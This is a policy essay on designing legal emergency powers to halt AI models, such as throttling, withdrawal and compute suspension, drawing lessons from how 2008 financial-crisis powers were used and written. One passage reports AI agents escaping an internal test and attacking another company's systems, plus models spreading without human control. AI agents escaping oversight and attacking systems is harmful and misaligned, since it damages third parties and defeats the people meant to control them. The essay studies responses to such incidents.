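# Designing legal emergency authorities for fast-moving AI incidents: lessons from the 2008 financial crisis

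## What is an emergency authority, and why compare AI with 2008?

An emergency authority is a legal power that lets officials act in a crisis without waiting for the hearings, rulemaking or legislation that would normally come first. Governments hold such powers over contaminated food, unsafe aircraft, epidemics and failing banks. Legislators are now drafting them for artificial intelligence, where officials would be able to order that a model be taken offline or that the computers running it be cut off.

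Several writers on AI governance have turned to the 2008 financial crisis for guidance, because within a few years governments used old emergency powers, wrote new ones and cut some of them back. The comparison has one large weakness, which is that most of the 2008 powers let governments give firms money, whereas AI powers would let them stop firms from acting.

### The parts of an emergency authority

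Emergency powers are an exception to the normal design of government. The Brennan Center (2018), a New York law and policy institute, begins its guide to them by observing that America's founders separated powers to keep any one branch from amassing too many, but that a president might still need more in an emergency. A careful statute limits the exception by specifying six things: the trigger (the facts or finding that must exist before anyone may use the power), the holder, the permitted acts, the duration, the review, and the remedy for misuse.

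Section 12 of Britain's *Food Safety Act 1990*, which covers businesses such as restaurants, has all six. The trigger is an imminent risk of injury to health. The holder is an authorised officer of the food enforcement authority, who needs nobody's permission. The permitted act is a notice that imposes a prohibition on the business, which can mean closing it that day, and anyone who knowingly defies the notice commits an offence. The notice lapses after three days unless the officer applies to a magistrates' court (in Scotland, to the sheriff). The court then provides the review by deciding whether the risk is real. The remedy is compensation for any loss, which the authority must pay the owner unless the officer applied in time and the court declares that the risk existed when the officer served the notice. An owner who has cleaned up can ask the authority to lift the notice, and the authority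 must answer within 14 days.

Lawyers would call the notice a provisional order, an emergency order that is based on a preliminary judgement and lapses unless a full finding follows. The three-day limit is a sunset, a date on which a power or order ends unless someone renews it.

Under American food law, set out in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, the government must find a reasonable probability that a food is adulterated or misbranded and will cause serious harm or death. It must then give the company a chance to stop selling the food voluntarily. If the company refuses, the government can order it to stop distribution immediately, but must offer a hearing within two days and cancel the order if the grounds for it are inadequate. No official below the Commissioner of Food and Drugs can order a recall, whereas in Britain a junior official can act. British law also makes the authority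 pay for its mistakes, but the American section has no compensation clause and relies on the fast hearing instead.

For other consumer goods, the danger may be just as urgent, but Congress left the decision to a judge. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* lets the Consumer Product Safety Commission file a fast lawsuit asking a federal court to act against a product that presents an "imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness, or severe personal injury". This provision does not let the agency act without the court.

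Loose drafting of any one part can undo the others. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, praises the state's 1976 emergency statute for naming triggers such as floods, epidemics and oil spills, but notes that the list is "not limited to" those events. A second Michigan law, since repealed, had a vague trigger and no time limit. The Mackinac Center notes that the state's supreme court cited the missing limit as one reason for ruling the governor's use of that law unconstitutional. Time limits on emergency orders in the American states range from five days to six months, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures' *Legislative Oversight of Emergency Executive Powers*.

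Review after the fact is a check by courts, legislatures or auditors on how an official used an emergency power. It matters greatly because agency stop orders in fields from aviation to export control take effect without a judge's prior approval, and courts can examine them only afterward, as Perez (2026) observes in *The Law of Stop*.

### The 2008 crisis in brief

Banks and investment firms held assets that would take years to pay off, such as mortgages, and financed them with loans that fell due within days or overnight. Many of these loans were "repos", in which the borrower hands over securities as collateral for cash. When American house prices fell, lenders could not tell which firms would bear the losses, and none wanted to be the last one left holding collateral that was losing value. Ben Bernanke, then chair of the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, explained in *Some Reflections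 on the Crisis and the Policy Response* (2012) that firms that lost their funding had to sell assets, the sales pushed prices down, and lower prices drove away more lenders.

In 2008, a large financial firm could fail overnight. On 13 March the ready funds of Bear Stearns, an investment bank, fell from $12.4 billion to $2 billion, according to testimony quoted in Calculated Risk's *Testimony on Bear Stearns* (2008). That evening officials learned that Bear Stearns expected to file for bankruptcy in the morning. They agreed on a loan after a 5 a.m. call, Geithner told the Senate in *Actions by the New York Fed in Response to Liquidity Pressures* (2008). Two days later the Federal Reserve opened lending to other large securities dealers under section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which allows emergency lending beyond ordinary banks.

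The panic returned in September, when the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. In response, the Federal Reserve lent to the insurer AIG and to frozen markets, the Treasury put public capital into banks after Congress passed a rescue act, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, guaranteed new bank debt (Bernanke, 2009, *Reflections on a Year of Crisis*). European governments did much the same.

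Rescues of this kind create moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk or less care when someone else is likely to bear the consequences. Christopher Cox, then chair of the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), asked in *A Brave New World For Financial Regulation* (2008) how a government backstop could coexist with "strong market incentives for risk management".

### What officials could order in an AI incident

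A developer trains a model on large numbers of specialised chips. Training produces weights, the numbers that make up the model, and anyone who holds them can run it. With a hosted model, the developer or a partner keeps the weights on computers it controls, usually in a data centre. Every user request goes over the internet to these computers, which the provider can switch off.

That chain, from developer to weights to host to data centre to user, offers several places to intervene. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists steps that a developer could take by itself when a deployed model proves dangerous. An official order could require most of these steps, and could also go to the company that owns the computers.

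| Order | Who carries it out | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Throttling | Developer or host | The model keeps running, under a cap on requests, users or connected applications |
| Removing a capability | Developer or host | The model stays available but loses a function, such as web browsing, or a filter blocks certain outputs |
| Restricting users | Developer or host | Some people, groups or countries lose access while others keep it |
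| Full withdrawal | Developer and every host | All users lose access, though the developer still has the weights and can restore service |
| Compute suspension | Data centre operator or cloud company | The computing behind the model stops or shrinks, which can halt training and internal use too |

The milder orders matter because a full stop can itself do harm. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, both by choice, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that few customers depended on either. Withdrawing a model that businesses have built into their products could break those products and, in some industries, lead to deaths. In one of their invented scenarios, a company raises its hourly limit on requests, which makes autonomous agents practical, and someone uses the agents to run a destabilisation campaign against a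 small country. Instead of withdrawing the model, the company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has already approved as safety-critical, such as emergency services.

Restricting users has a precedent. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and the company responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) lists the case among responses to AI incidents. Such an order works only if the provider can tell which users it covers. In June 2026 a US order to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models led to the models' full withdrawal because, as Perez recounts, the company could not sort its users by nationality.

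Withdrawal stops only the service that outsiders use. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents escaped from an internal test and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Taking OpenAI's public products offline would not have stopped them. An order to cut off their computing power might have, but only if someone had known where the attack came from, and by Perez's account OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) similarly points out that compute providers could deny hardware to a model that is spreading without human control.

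### Why published weights escape

All five orders depend on somebody controlling the copy of the model that is causing trouble. Nobody controls all the copies of an open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights for anyone to download. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do, including monitoring use, limiting the rate of use, revoking access and discontinuing the model, and notes that the developer can do none of these things to a copy that someone has downloaded. The new holder can remove the safety mechanisms, shrink the model to run on cheaper machines and pass the result on, all without the developer's knowledge.

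An order could still have some effect. Download sites can delete the files, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as a significant barrier to casual malicious users. A cloud company can shut down a copy on its own machines if it knows the copy is there. But a determined user can keep a private copy or find a reposted one, and according to the report, there is no way to roll back every copy. The developer also cannot count on users to install a repair. Copies are also hard to trace because open-weight models often pass through many rounds of modification in several countries, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes.

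Stolen or leaked weights pose the same problem. In practice, therefore, an emergency authority over AI is mostly a power over hosted models, and it covers less of the danger as open-weight models improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that the capability gap between the leading open-weight and closed models had narrowed since January 2025.

### Paying firms and stopping them

The case for studying 2008 rests mainly on what it shows about preparation. Chatham House, the London policy institute, compared the financial crisis with the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic to draw lessons for AI. It attributes the speed of the financial response to concentrated authority and existing institutions, and argues that crises accelerate legal mandates and emergency procedures but rarely create them. *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis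 Scale of Commitment*, by Paech, a financial lawyer at the London School of Economics, makes a similar point about banking. Officials improvised over Bear Stearns and Lehman, and did better with Silicon Valley Bank because they had procedures ready. As early as April 2008, Cox (2008), in *Testimony Concerning Recent Events in the Credit Markets*, reminded senators that Congress had given the FDIC power to step in early at troubled banks but had made no such provision for investment banks.

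Preparing for AI will be harder in at least one respect. Paech notes that financial supervisors could unite around the single aim of stability, whereas digital regulators face open political conflict over privacy, competition, free expression and innovation. Chatham House also lists among the advantages of 2008 that the mechanism of contagion was well understood. In an AI incident, officials may have to act before engineers agree on what the model did.

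Firms are more likely to challenge an emergency order to stop than an emergency loan. A firm that needs cash by morning will usually accept the lender's terms and has little reason to question the lender's authority. But a firm ordered to withdraw an AI system loses revenue and customers, so it has good reason to ask which statute allowed the order and what evidence supported it. A withdrawal order may therefore need a stronger legal basis than a loan.

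Some 2008 measures did stop or seize something, and they are the closer precedents. The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant US mortgage companies, took control of both. The FDIC took over Washington Mutual, a large savings bank, the British government nationalised the mortgage lender Bradford & Bingley, and Iceland put its three largest banks into receivership. Bernanke mentions all of these in his account of the year. The SEC also temporarily banned short selling, or betting on a fall in price, in the shares of financial companies.

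Even a bank seizure differs from a withdrawal order, because officials who take over a bank generally want it to keep serving its depositors under new control, while a withdrawal order takes the service away from its users. Grounding an aircraft is closer in that respect. In March 2019 the US aviation regulator barred flights of the Boeing 737 MAX within days of a second fatal crash and, as Perez stresses, before any finding of cause. But the regulator had a settled statute and long practice in using it. A government facing an AI emergency today is much closer to the position of officials in 2008, who had to stretch old powers and ask for new ones during the crisis.

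## How were the crisis powers already in law used in 2008?

For most of 2008, American officials fought the panic with powers Congress had granted years or decades earlier, often for a different kind of emergency. The act that let the Treasury put public money into banks did not pass until 3 October. By then the Federal Reserve had lent to an insurer under a Depression-era clause, the Treasury had used a currency fund to guarantee money market funds, and the SEC had banned short selling in hundreds of financial stocks. A few days after the act passed, Britain froze the assets of an Icelandic bank under an anti-terrorism act.

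| Power | Original purpose | Use in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Section 13(3), Federal Reserve Act (1932) | Loans to people and businesses that banks had turned away | Loans to investment banks, an insurer and frozen markets |
| Exchange Stabilization Fund (1934) | Steadying the dollar's exchange rate | Guarantee of money market funds |
| Section 12(k), Securities Exchange Act (emergency clause added in 1990) | Temporary orders to calm disorderly markets | Ban on short sales in about 800 financial stocks |
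| Systemic risk exception (1991) | Helping a failing bank at more than the lowest cost | Guarantees for new bank debt and for Citigroup's assets |
| Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act, Part 2 (2001) | Freezing the assets of foreign persons who threaten Britain | Freezing the assets of Landsbanki |

### Section 13(3) before the crisis

The Federal Reserve, or Fed, has a Board of Governors in Washington and twelve regional Reserve Banks, which make the loans. Normally they lend only to banks. Section 13(3), which Congress added in July 1932, let them lend to any "individual, partnership, or corporation" on four conditions. The Board had to find "unusual and exigent circumstances", and at least five of its members had to vote for the loan. The borrower had to be unable to get adequate credit from other banks. The loan also had to be "secured to the satisfaction" of the Reserve Bank that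 made it, which usually meant collateral.

Sastry (2018), in *The Political Origins of Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act*, concluded from the legislative history that the drafters of Section 13(3) wanted the Fed to lend directly to individuals and non-financial businesses that could not borrow privately. The Fed did little such lending. It lent just $1.5 million under the section during the Depression, according to Wallach (2015), in *To the Edge*, a study of the legality of the 2008 rescues. The Board invoked the section again during market disruptions in 1966 and 1969 but made no loans.

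Until 1991, Section 13(3) would have been of little use to an investment bank, because a borrower could offer only the kinds of paper that the Fed accepted from ordinary banks. These were mostly short-term notes that financed a step in making or selling goods. In Sastry's example, a furniture maker buys $100 of raw materials and promises to pay in thirty days, once it has sold the furniture. The supplier can take that promise to a bank for cash, and the bank can take it to the Fed. Investment banks held bonds and mortgage securities instead. Congress dropped the restriction in 1991 after considering the 1987 stock market crash and the needs of securities dealers, according to Business Law Today's *Revised Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act*. Wallach writes that there was little debate.

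Nobody had defined the collateral test precisely. Courts have generally declined to examine the Fed's monetary decisions, so there were no rulings to consult. The Fed's general counsel wrote in a 1973 treatise that the Fed should lend only to creditworthy borrowers. The Board's general counsel later told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, "You have to be pretty confident you will be repaid." The section did not specify how confident the Reserve Bank had to be, or who could challenge its judgement.

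### Bear Stearns

The Board first invoked section 13(3) on 11 March 2008, two days before Bear Stearns ran out of cash. It created a programme to lend securities dealers up to $200 billion in Treasury bonds in exchange for the mortgage securities that investors had begun to distrust. The announcement did not mention section 13(3). Wallach finds this understandable, since reviving such an obscure power might have signalled that the crisis was worse than people thought. Many traders still took the programme as a sign that Bear Stearns was about to fail, which may have brought the failure closer.

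Early on 14 March, the Board met to approve a loan to Bear Stearns. Two of its seven seats were vacant, so the voting rule required all five members to vote, but one of them, Frederic Mishkin, was travelling abroad and could not be reached. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress had added a clause that let fewer than five members act if they were unanimous and action was necessary to prevent serious harm to the economy or the financial system. The four available members used this clause to approve a loan of $12.9 billion, made through the bank JPMorgan Chase and secured by $13.8 billion of Bear Stearns's assets.

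The loan was for a period "not to exceed" 28 days, and Bear Stearns expected to have the full 28 days. But by Friday evening officials had decided that the money would not keep the firm going past the weekend. They told its executives that the loan would end on Monday, and that the firm must find a buyer by Sunday night or file for bankruptcy. The Fed had no power to order a sale, but it brought one about by using its clear right to end the loan.

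JPMorgan was the only realistic buyer, and it would not take all of Bear Stearns's hard-to-value assets. In the final deal, the New York Fed lent $29 billion to Maiden Lane LLC, a company it had created to buy the assets. JPMorgan lent another $1 billion, which would absorb the first losses. The Fed would bear any losses beyond that and keep any gain left after both loans were repaid.

This kind of arrangement looks more like a purchase than a loan, and section 13(3) authorised only loans. One former senior Fed official said it looked like equity. A legal scholar also objected that the borrower had to be unable to get credit elsewhere, which was not clearly true of Maiden Lane, a shell the Fed had just set up. Paul Volcker, a former Fed chair, said in April that the Fed had gone "to the very edge" of its powers. Bernanke and Timothy Geithner, who ran the New York Fed, told Congress that they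 had simply lent against collateral.

Few in Congress pressed the point. In July Barney Frank, who chaired the House committee on financial services, privately urged officials to interpret their powers broadly and not to ask for new ones until they were sure of getting them. It also helped that by June 2012 Maiden Lane had raised enough money from its assets to repay the Fed with interest.

### The refusal to lend to Lehman Brothers

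Lehman Brothers, a larger investment bank, lost its funding during the week of 8 September. Officials tried to sell it that weekend and by Sunday had nearly persuaded Barclays, a British bank, to buy it. The British regulator would not let Barclays guarantee Lehman's trades without a shareholder vote, which would have taken a month or more. The regulator hinted that a guarantee from the New York Fed might change its position, but Fed officials replied that section 13(3) gave them no authority to issue one. Lehman filed for bankruptcy at 1:45 on Monday morning.

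Officials have given more than one explanation for why the Fed did not lend to Lehman directly, as it had in effect lent to Bear Stearns, and the reason is still disputed. On the day of the bankruptcy, the Treasury Secretary, Henry Paulson, said he had never considered it appropriate to risk taxpayers' money on Lehman. Bernanke told Congress on 23 September that officials had "declined to commit public funds" because investors had had time to prepare for a failure. He first said on 7 October that Lehman had lacked enough collateral for a legal loan. In 2010 he told the Inquiry Commission that officials could have saved the firm only "by breaking the law", and that he regretted not being more straightforward in his September testimony.

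Laurence Ball, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, tested that explanation in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2016). He used Lehman's accounts, Fed records, and the emails and interviews that the Inquiry Commission and the bankruptcy court's examiner had gathered under subpoena to examine how much cash Lehman needed and how much collateral it could have offered.

Ball's simplest calculation assumes the worst possible run on Lehman. Lehman reported assets of about $600 billion, but other banks thought it had overvalued them by $15 billion to $30 billion, so Ball uses $570 billion. Its debts came to roughly the same amount, but $115 billion of them were unsecured and not due for at least a year. If every other creditor had demanded immediate repayment, Lehman would have needed a $455 billion loan from the Fed. Repaying its secured lenders would have released the assets they held, so Lehman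 could have pledged all $570 billion to the Fed as collateral, about 25 percent more than the loan.

A real run would probably have been smaller. Ball estimates that about $88 billion would have kept Lehman open for weeks or months, although he calls the exercise speculative. Lehman had at least $131 billion of assets that qualified for the Primary Dealer Credit Facility, the programme for securities dealers that the Fed had opened on the weekend Bear Stearns was sold. On these figures, the Board would not have needed to invoke section 13(3) again.

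The Fed instead restricted Lehman's access to the facility. It lent between $20 billion and $28 billion to Lehman's New York dealer after the parent company failed, but refused to lend to the London dealer, whose obligations the parent had guaranteed. It also barred the New York dealer from borrowing against assets it had not held the previous Friday, so Lehman could not move collateral to that dealer and borrow against it. A week later the Fed gave the London dealers of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch the access it had denied Lehman's London dealer.

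Ball also looked for evidence that officials had examined Lehman's collateral and judged it inadequate. *Fed Discussions of Collateral and Liquidity Support* (Ball, 2018), a chapter of his later book, reports that officials discussed lending to Lehman at length before the bankruptcy but said almost nothing about legal authority or whether the collateral was adequate. When the Inquiry Commission asked Bernanke for a dollar figure for the shortfall, he did not supply one. The New York Fed's general counsel testified that a loan to the parent company was "never seriously considered". Ball concludes that Paulson, who had no legal say over Fed loans, largely made the decision not to lend, partly because the earlier rescues had brought him so much criticism.

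Money and Banking's commentary *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy* doubts that Lehman was solvent, that the Fed could lend to an insolvent firm, and that a loan would have contained the crisis. Lehman's solvency is uncertain. Ball estimates that its net worth was between minus $2 billion and plus $13 billion. But as he points out, section 13(3) did not then require a borrower to be solvent, only to have good security. A firm with slightly more debts than assets can still have plenty of collateral for a new loan if much of its debt is unsecured. It is harder to know whether a loan would have prevented the wider panic, and Ball does not claim that Lehman would have survived for good.

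Ball's evidence about what officials discussed is more persuasive than any estimate of what would have happened next. It suggests that the legal explanation came after the decision. That does not make the refusal illegal, because the section left the judgement about security to the Reserve Bank and did not oblige the Fed to lend to anyone. The Fed could lawfully have refused on policy grounds, but it would then have had to defend the policy.

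### The AIG loan

AIG, one of the world's largest insurers, had sold contracts that protected banks against losses on mortgage securities. Many of the contracts required AIG to hand over more collateral if rating agencies downgraded the securities or AIG itself. By the evening of 15 September, AIG was about $60 billion short, and bankers had failed to arrange a $75 billion private loan. Geithner had been telling the company for days to expect nothing from the Fed. Early the next morning, with markets falling after Lehman's bankruptcy, officials decided that they could not let AIG fail.

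The Board unanimously invoked section 13(3) again, and the New York Fed offered AIG a loan of up to $85 billion at around 12.5 percent interest, with all of AIG's assets as collateral. The government took a 79.9 percent stake, and Paulson told the chief executive to resign. Geithner refused to negotiate the terms, and AIG's directors accepted them by ten votes to one.

As with Maiden Lane, critics argued that the Fed had stretched the meaning of "loan". Two law professors immediately said that it had effectively bought the company, while another defended the deal because the Fed's claim on AIG ranked ahead of other creditors and behaved like debt. AIG's shareholders later sued over the terms. The contrast with Lehman was more controversial. Fed officials said that AIG had good collateral and Lehman did not, but Ball considers the AIG loan the riskier of the two. Its collateral included shares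 in insurance companies that did not trade on any market and might have been worth less than the loan. Wallach is less critical of the Fed here, noting that AIG did turn out to have real value.

That evening Paulson and Bernanke explained the loan to congressional leaders. Frank asked whether the Fed even had $80 billion, and Bernanke said it had $800 billion. Frank later said this was when most of the leaders first grasped how much the Fed could do under section 13(3). Sastry lists sixteen facilities and other arrangements that the Fed authorised under the section between March and November 2008, and lending peaked at more than $700 billion. Six of the sixteen were open to whole classes of borrower, and the rest helped particular firms. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* calls the tailored aid to AIG, Bear Stearns, Citigroup and Bank of America the more controversial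 part. *Emergency Tools* (2016) describes how Congress later abolished the Fed's power to rescue a single firm in this way.

### A currency fund guarantees money market funds

Money market funds invest in short-term debt and try to keep each share worth exactly one dollar, so many investors treat them as bank accounts. The Reserve Primary Fund had $62.4 billion of assets, including $785 million of Lehman debt. Its directors had assumed that the government would rescue Lehman as it had rescued Bear Stearns. After Lehman's bankruptcy, investors asked for almost $40 billion back within two days, and on 16 September the fund cut the value of its shares to 97 cents. Investors then pulled $170 billion out of money market funds in a week. Large companies relied on these funds to buy their short-term debt, and officials feared that some companies would soon be unable to pay their staff.

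The Treasury wanted to guarantee investors in money market funds, but Congress had not set aside money for this. It turned to the Exchange Stabilization Fund, which Congress had created in 1934 to steady the dollar against other currencies and which the Treasury could use with only the president's approval. In 1995 the Clinton administration had stretched the fund's purpose by lending $20 billion from it to Mexico after Congress proved unwilling to help. On 19 September 2008 the Treasury announced that it would use up to $50 billion from the fund for the guarantee.

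A 1970 amendment let the fund deal in "other instruments of credit and securities" as well as gold and foreign exchange, and the Treasury's lawyers treated a guarantee as an instrument of credit. They also reasoned that a guarantee would steady the economy and therefore the dollar. The fund had never guaranteed anything before. The Treasury's general counsel, Robert Hoyt, later admitted that connecting the plan to exchange rates was "a bit of a legal stretch". Wallach calls the justification "farcically thin".

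The Treasury announced the guarantee before officials had settled the details. Bankers were furious because the government insured bank deposits only up to $100,000 but had apparently offered money market funds unlimited cover. Sheila Bair, who chaired the FDIC, warned that depositors would move their money to the funds. The Treasury then limited the guarantee to money already in the funds on 19 September and charged funds a fee to join. The 1,486 funds that joined held 93 percent of the industry's assets, and the Treasury never had to pay out on the guarantee.

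Congress hardly objected, though it soon prohibited the Treasury from using the fund this way again. No court could review the Treasury's reasoning, because nobody had ever had legal standing to challenge the fund's operations. Investors, funds and companies all gained from the guarantee, and the bankers complained about its scope.

### The FDIC's systemic risk exception

Congress drafted the systemic risk exception much more tightly. The *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991*, which also widened section 13(3), required the FDIC to deal with failing banks in whatever way cost the insurance fund least. That usually meant protecting insured depositors and letting other creditors take losses. The exception allowed a more generous rescue if the cheapest method would have "serious adverse effects on economic conditions or financial stability" and the rescue would reduce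 them. Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve Board had to recommend it in writing, and the Treasury Secretary had to agree after consulting the president.

No one used the exception for almost seventeen years. On 25 September 2008 Washington Mutual's regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, closed the bank, and the FDIC sold it to JPMorgan Chase without using the exception. The bank's bondholders took heavy losses. Creditors then pulled their money out of Wachovia, another large bank. By 29 September all three agencies had agreed to invoke the exception so that Citigroup could buy Wachovia's banking business, with the FDIC sharing losses on a $312 billion pool of loans. The requirement for several bodies to agree had delayed them by only a weekend. Within days Wells Fargo offered to buy all of Wachovia without government help, and the FDIC never had to pay.

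Two weeks later the agencies applied the exception to the entire industry. The FDIC guaranteed newly issued bank debt and insured certain business accounts without limit. The debt guarantee also covered bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, which have no insured deposits of their own. Guaranteed debt peaked at about $346 billion in 2009. The agencies used the exception again in November to help guarantee about $306 billion of Citigroup's assets. They announced a similar plan for Bank of America in January 2009 but never completed it.

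The exception referred to "an insured depository institution" in the singular, so it was unclear whether it permitted an industry-wide guarantee. The agencies read it as allowing them to help all banks at once when the danger came from the system as a whole. In a 2010 review of these decisions, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found some support for that reading but considered it open to question, and suggested that Congress clarify the requirements. Several bodies had to agree to the decision, but the people who approved it were all executive or central bank officials facing the same panic, and they had little reason to argue for a narrow reading.

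### The short-selling ban

In September 2008 the heads of several financial firms blamed short sellers for driving down their shares and frightening their lenders. On 18 September the SEC banned short sales in 799 financial stocks, and exchanges later raised the total to nearly 1,000.

The SEC imposed the short-selling ban under section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act, which lets it issue emergency orders at once, without the usual notice and public comment. The section's definition of an emergency includes sudden and excessive swings in share prices that threaten fair and orderly markets. An order can last up to ten business days, which the SEC can extend to a total of thirty calendar days if it finds that the emergency continues. Wallach judges that the ban had a fairly firm legal basis. The SEC extended it once and let it end on 8 October, three business days after the bank rescue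 act became law.

Two groups of economists have studied whether the ban on short selling worked. In *Shackling Short Sellers*, Boehmer, Jones and Zhang (2013) compared American stocks covered by the ban with similar stocks that investors could still sell short. Short selling in large covered companies fell by about 77 percent, but the ban had no apparent effect on share prices. Trading became much more expensive in all but the smallest quarter of the covered companies, as the gap widened between the prices at which dealers would buy and sell.

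The effect of the American short-selling ban is hard to isolate because investors learned of the bank rescue plan and the money fund guarantee at almost the same time. Beber and Pagano (2013), in *Short-Selling Bans Around the World*, therefore used data on more than 16,000 stocks in 30 countries, whose bans began and ended on different dates and covered different companies. They found that the bans made shares harder to trade, made prices slower to reflect new information, and failed to support prices. American financial stocks were a possible exception to the last finding, but the rescue news could explain their rise.

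Cox, who had approved the ban as SEC chairman, came to regret it. In December 2008 he told Reuters that, given what the SEC had learned, he did not think it would take the same step again, since the costs appeared to outweigh the benefits. He also told the *Washington Post* that Paulson and Bernanke had pressed him hard, arguing that firms might fail if the SEC did not act immediately. Because the ban had a time limit, it ended after three weeks without anyone having to persuade the SEC to lift it, though the limit had not stopped the SEC from making a poor decision in a hurry.

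### Britain freezes Landsbanki's assets

Landsbanki, one of Iceland's three largest banks, ran an online savings business in Britain called Icesave, with about 300,000 customers. When the bank collapsed in early October, British ministers feared that Iceland would protect its own depositors but not the British ones, and that the bank's British assets would leave the country. On the morning of 8 October the Treasury ordered a freeze on Landsbanki's funds, which took effect ten minutes later.

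The legal basis for the freeze was Part 2 of the *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001*. Parliament had passed the act in response to the attacks of 11 September, but this part did not require a link to terrorism. The Treasury had to reasonably believe that a foreign government or someone resident abroad had taken, or was likely to take, action "to the detriment of the United Kingdom's economy". The freeze would lapse unless both Houses of Parliament approved it within 28 days, and it could last no more than two years. Parliament approved it, and the Treasury lifted it in June 2009.

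The Treasury had a good case on the act's wording alone, but the act's title mattered a great deal in Iceland, where the prime minister protested that Britain had treated a friendly country as a terrorist threat. For a time, the Treasury's website listed Landsbanki with al-Qaeda and the Taliban as targets of its financial sanctions. Tens of thousands of Icelanders signed a petition declaring that they were not terrorists. The Treasury also had to license necessary transactions by Landsbanki's London branch, because a complete freeze would have reduced the value of the assets the Treasury was trying to protect.

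### Broad, narrow and borrowed wording

The clause's broad wording let the Fed act overnight without going to Congress, but it gave outsiders little idea of when the Fed would act. Under the same clause, officials rescued Bear Stearns, refused to rescue Lehman and rescued AIG within about six months. Investors had to guess what a few people in Washington and New York were thinking. The directors of the Reserve Primary Fund guessed wrong, and their mistake spread the panic to money market funds. A clearer trigger might have reduced that uncertainty, though it could also have excluded a firm like AIG, which nobody had expected to need help.

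Narrow wording did restrain officials, even in the worst weeks. Paulson wanted the Treasury to back the Bear Stearns deal, but his general counsel told him that the Anti-Deficiency Act barred the department from committing money that Congress had not approved. He sent the Fed a letter of support instead, and the Fed took the risk. New York Fed staff also considered letting AIG's parent company fail while saving its insurance businesses, but dropped the idea because they thought it would require an act of Congress. But when one power was firmly limited, officials often looked for a looser one. The Treasury turned to the Exchange Stabilization Fund because it could not spend from its main accounts. Legislators who tighten one emergency authority therefore need to check which others officials could use in its place.

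Posner and Vermeule argue in *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* that legal limits matter less than politics. They contend that in a serious crisis, legislators and judges have too little information and time to do anything but hand power to the executive. The lack of resistance to the money fund guarantee fits their account. Wallach accepts that legality alone did not decide which measures the public would tolerate, but argues that clear prohibitions still changed what officials did, as the Anti-Deficiency Act shows.

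The two uses of borrowed statutes drew very different reactions. The money fund guarantee relied on a strained reading of a currency law, but it helped nearly everyone it affected and caused almost no protest. The Landsbanki freeze fitted the words of its statute much better, but it imposed costs on a foreign bank and offended a foreign government, and the dispute continued long after the immediate danger had passed. Officials who borrow a statute to stop someone from acting should expect similar protest, because the target has every reason to point out that legislators wrote the law for something else.

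## How were new crisis powers written during 2008?

The British and US governments reached the limits of their powers three times in 2008 and asked their legislatures for new ones. In February, Britain's Parliament passed an act to nationalise the bank Northern Rock. In July, the US Congress passed the Housing and Economic Recovery Act to reassure investors in the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In October, Congress passed the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act, which created a $700 billion rescue fund. Each time, officials described a limited use for the new power, legislators approved much wider wording, and within months officials went beyond the use they had described.

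### Britain nationalises Northern Rock

Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, relied heavily on short-term borrowing from investors. When investors stopped providing that funding in September 2007, the bank asked the Bank of England for help, and depositors queued to withdraw their savings. The Treasury guaranteed the deposits on 20 September and extended the guarantee to some of the bank's other debts in December, according to HM Treasury's *Banking (Special Provisions) Act 2008 Explanatory Notes* (2008). Britain had no permanent law for dealing with failing banks, so the government could support Northern Rock but not take control of it.

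Ministers announced on 17 February 2008, after months of looking for a private buyer, that they would nationalise the bank. The House of Commons took the 24-page bill through every stage in seven and a half hours on 19 February. The House of Lords, the unelected second chamber, finished with it on 21 February, and it became law that day.

The *Banking (Special Provisions) Act 2008* let the Treasury make transfer orders, which moved a bank's shares or its business to a public body or a private company without the shareholders' consent. The Treasury could make an order if it thought this "desirable" to avert a serious threat to the stability of the financial system, or to protect the public interest where it had already given the bank financial support, as it had with Northern Rock.

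The Treasury could also dismiss directors, change the terms of contracts and backdate parts of an order to the day it announced its plans. Another clause let it suspend any statute or rule of law, as far as the act's purposes required, and halt lawsuits against the bank. The Treasury had to set up a compensation scheme for the shareholders within three months. The valuer had to assume that the state had withdrawn all its support and would give no more, so that taxpayers would not pay shareholders for value that public money had created.

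A Lords committee that examines the powers bills give to ministers had about a day to review these powers. The House of Lords' *Select Committee on Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Fifth Report* concluded that they would have been inappropriate without the two stated purposes and a one-year limit on making transfer orders. Because of that limit, the committee had to consider only how the government then in office would use the powers, not how a later one might.

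The committee was less happy with the arrangements for review. The Treasury wanted its orders to take effect at once, with either House able to annul an order within 40 days. The committee pointed out that annulment would not reverse a completed transfer. It recommended that both Houses approve each order in draft, which they could do within a day. The government accepted this for compensation orders but not for transfer orders. MPs also rejected the peers' demand for an independent audit, BBC News reported in *Northern Rock bill to become law*.

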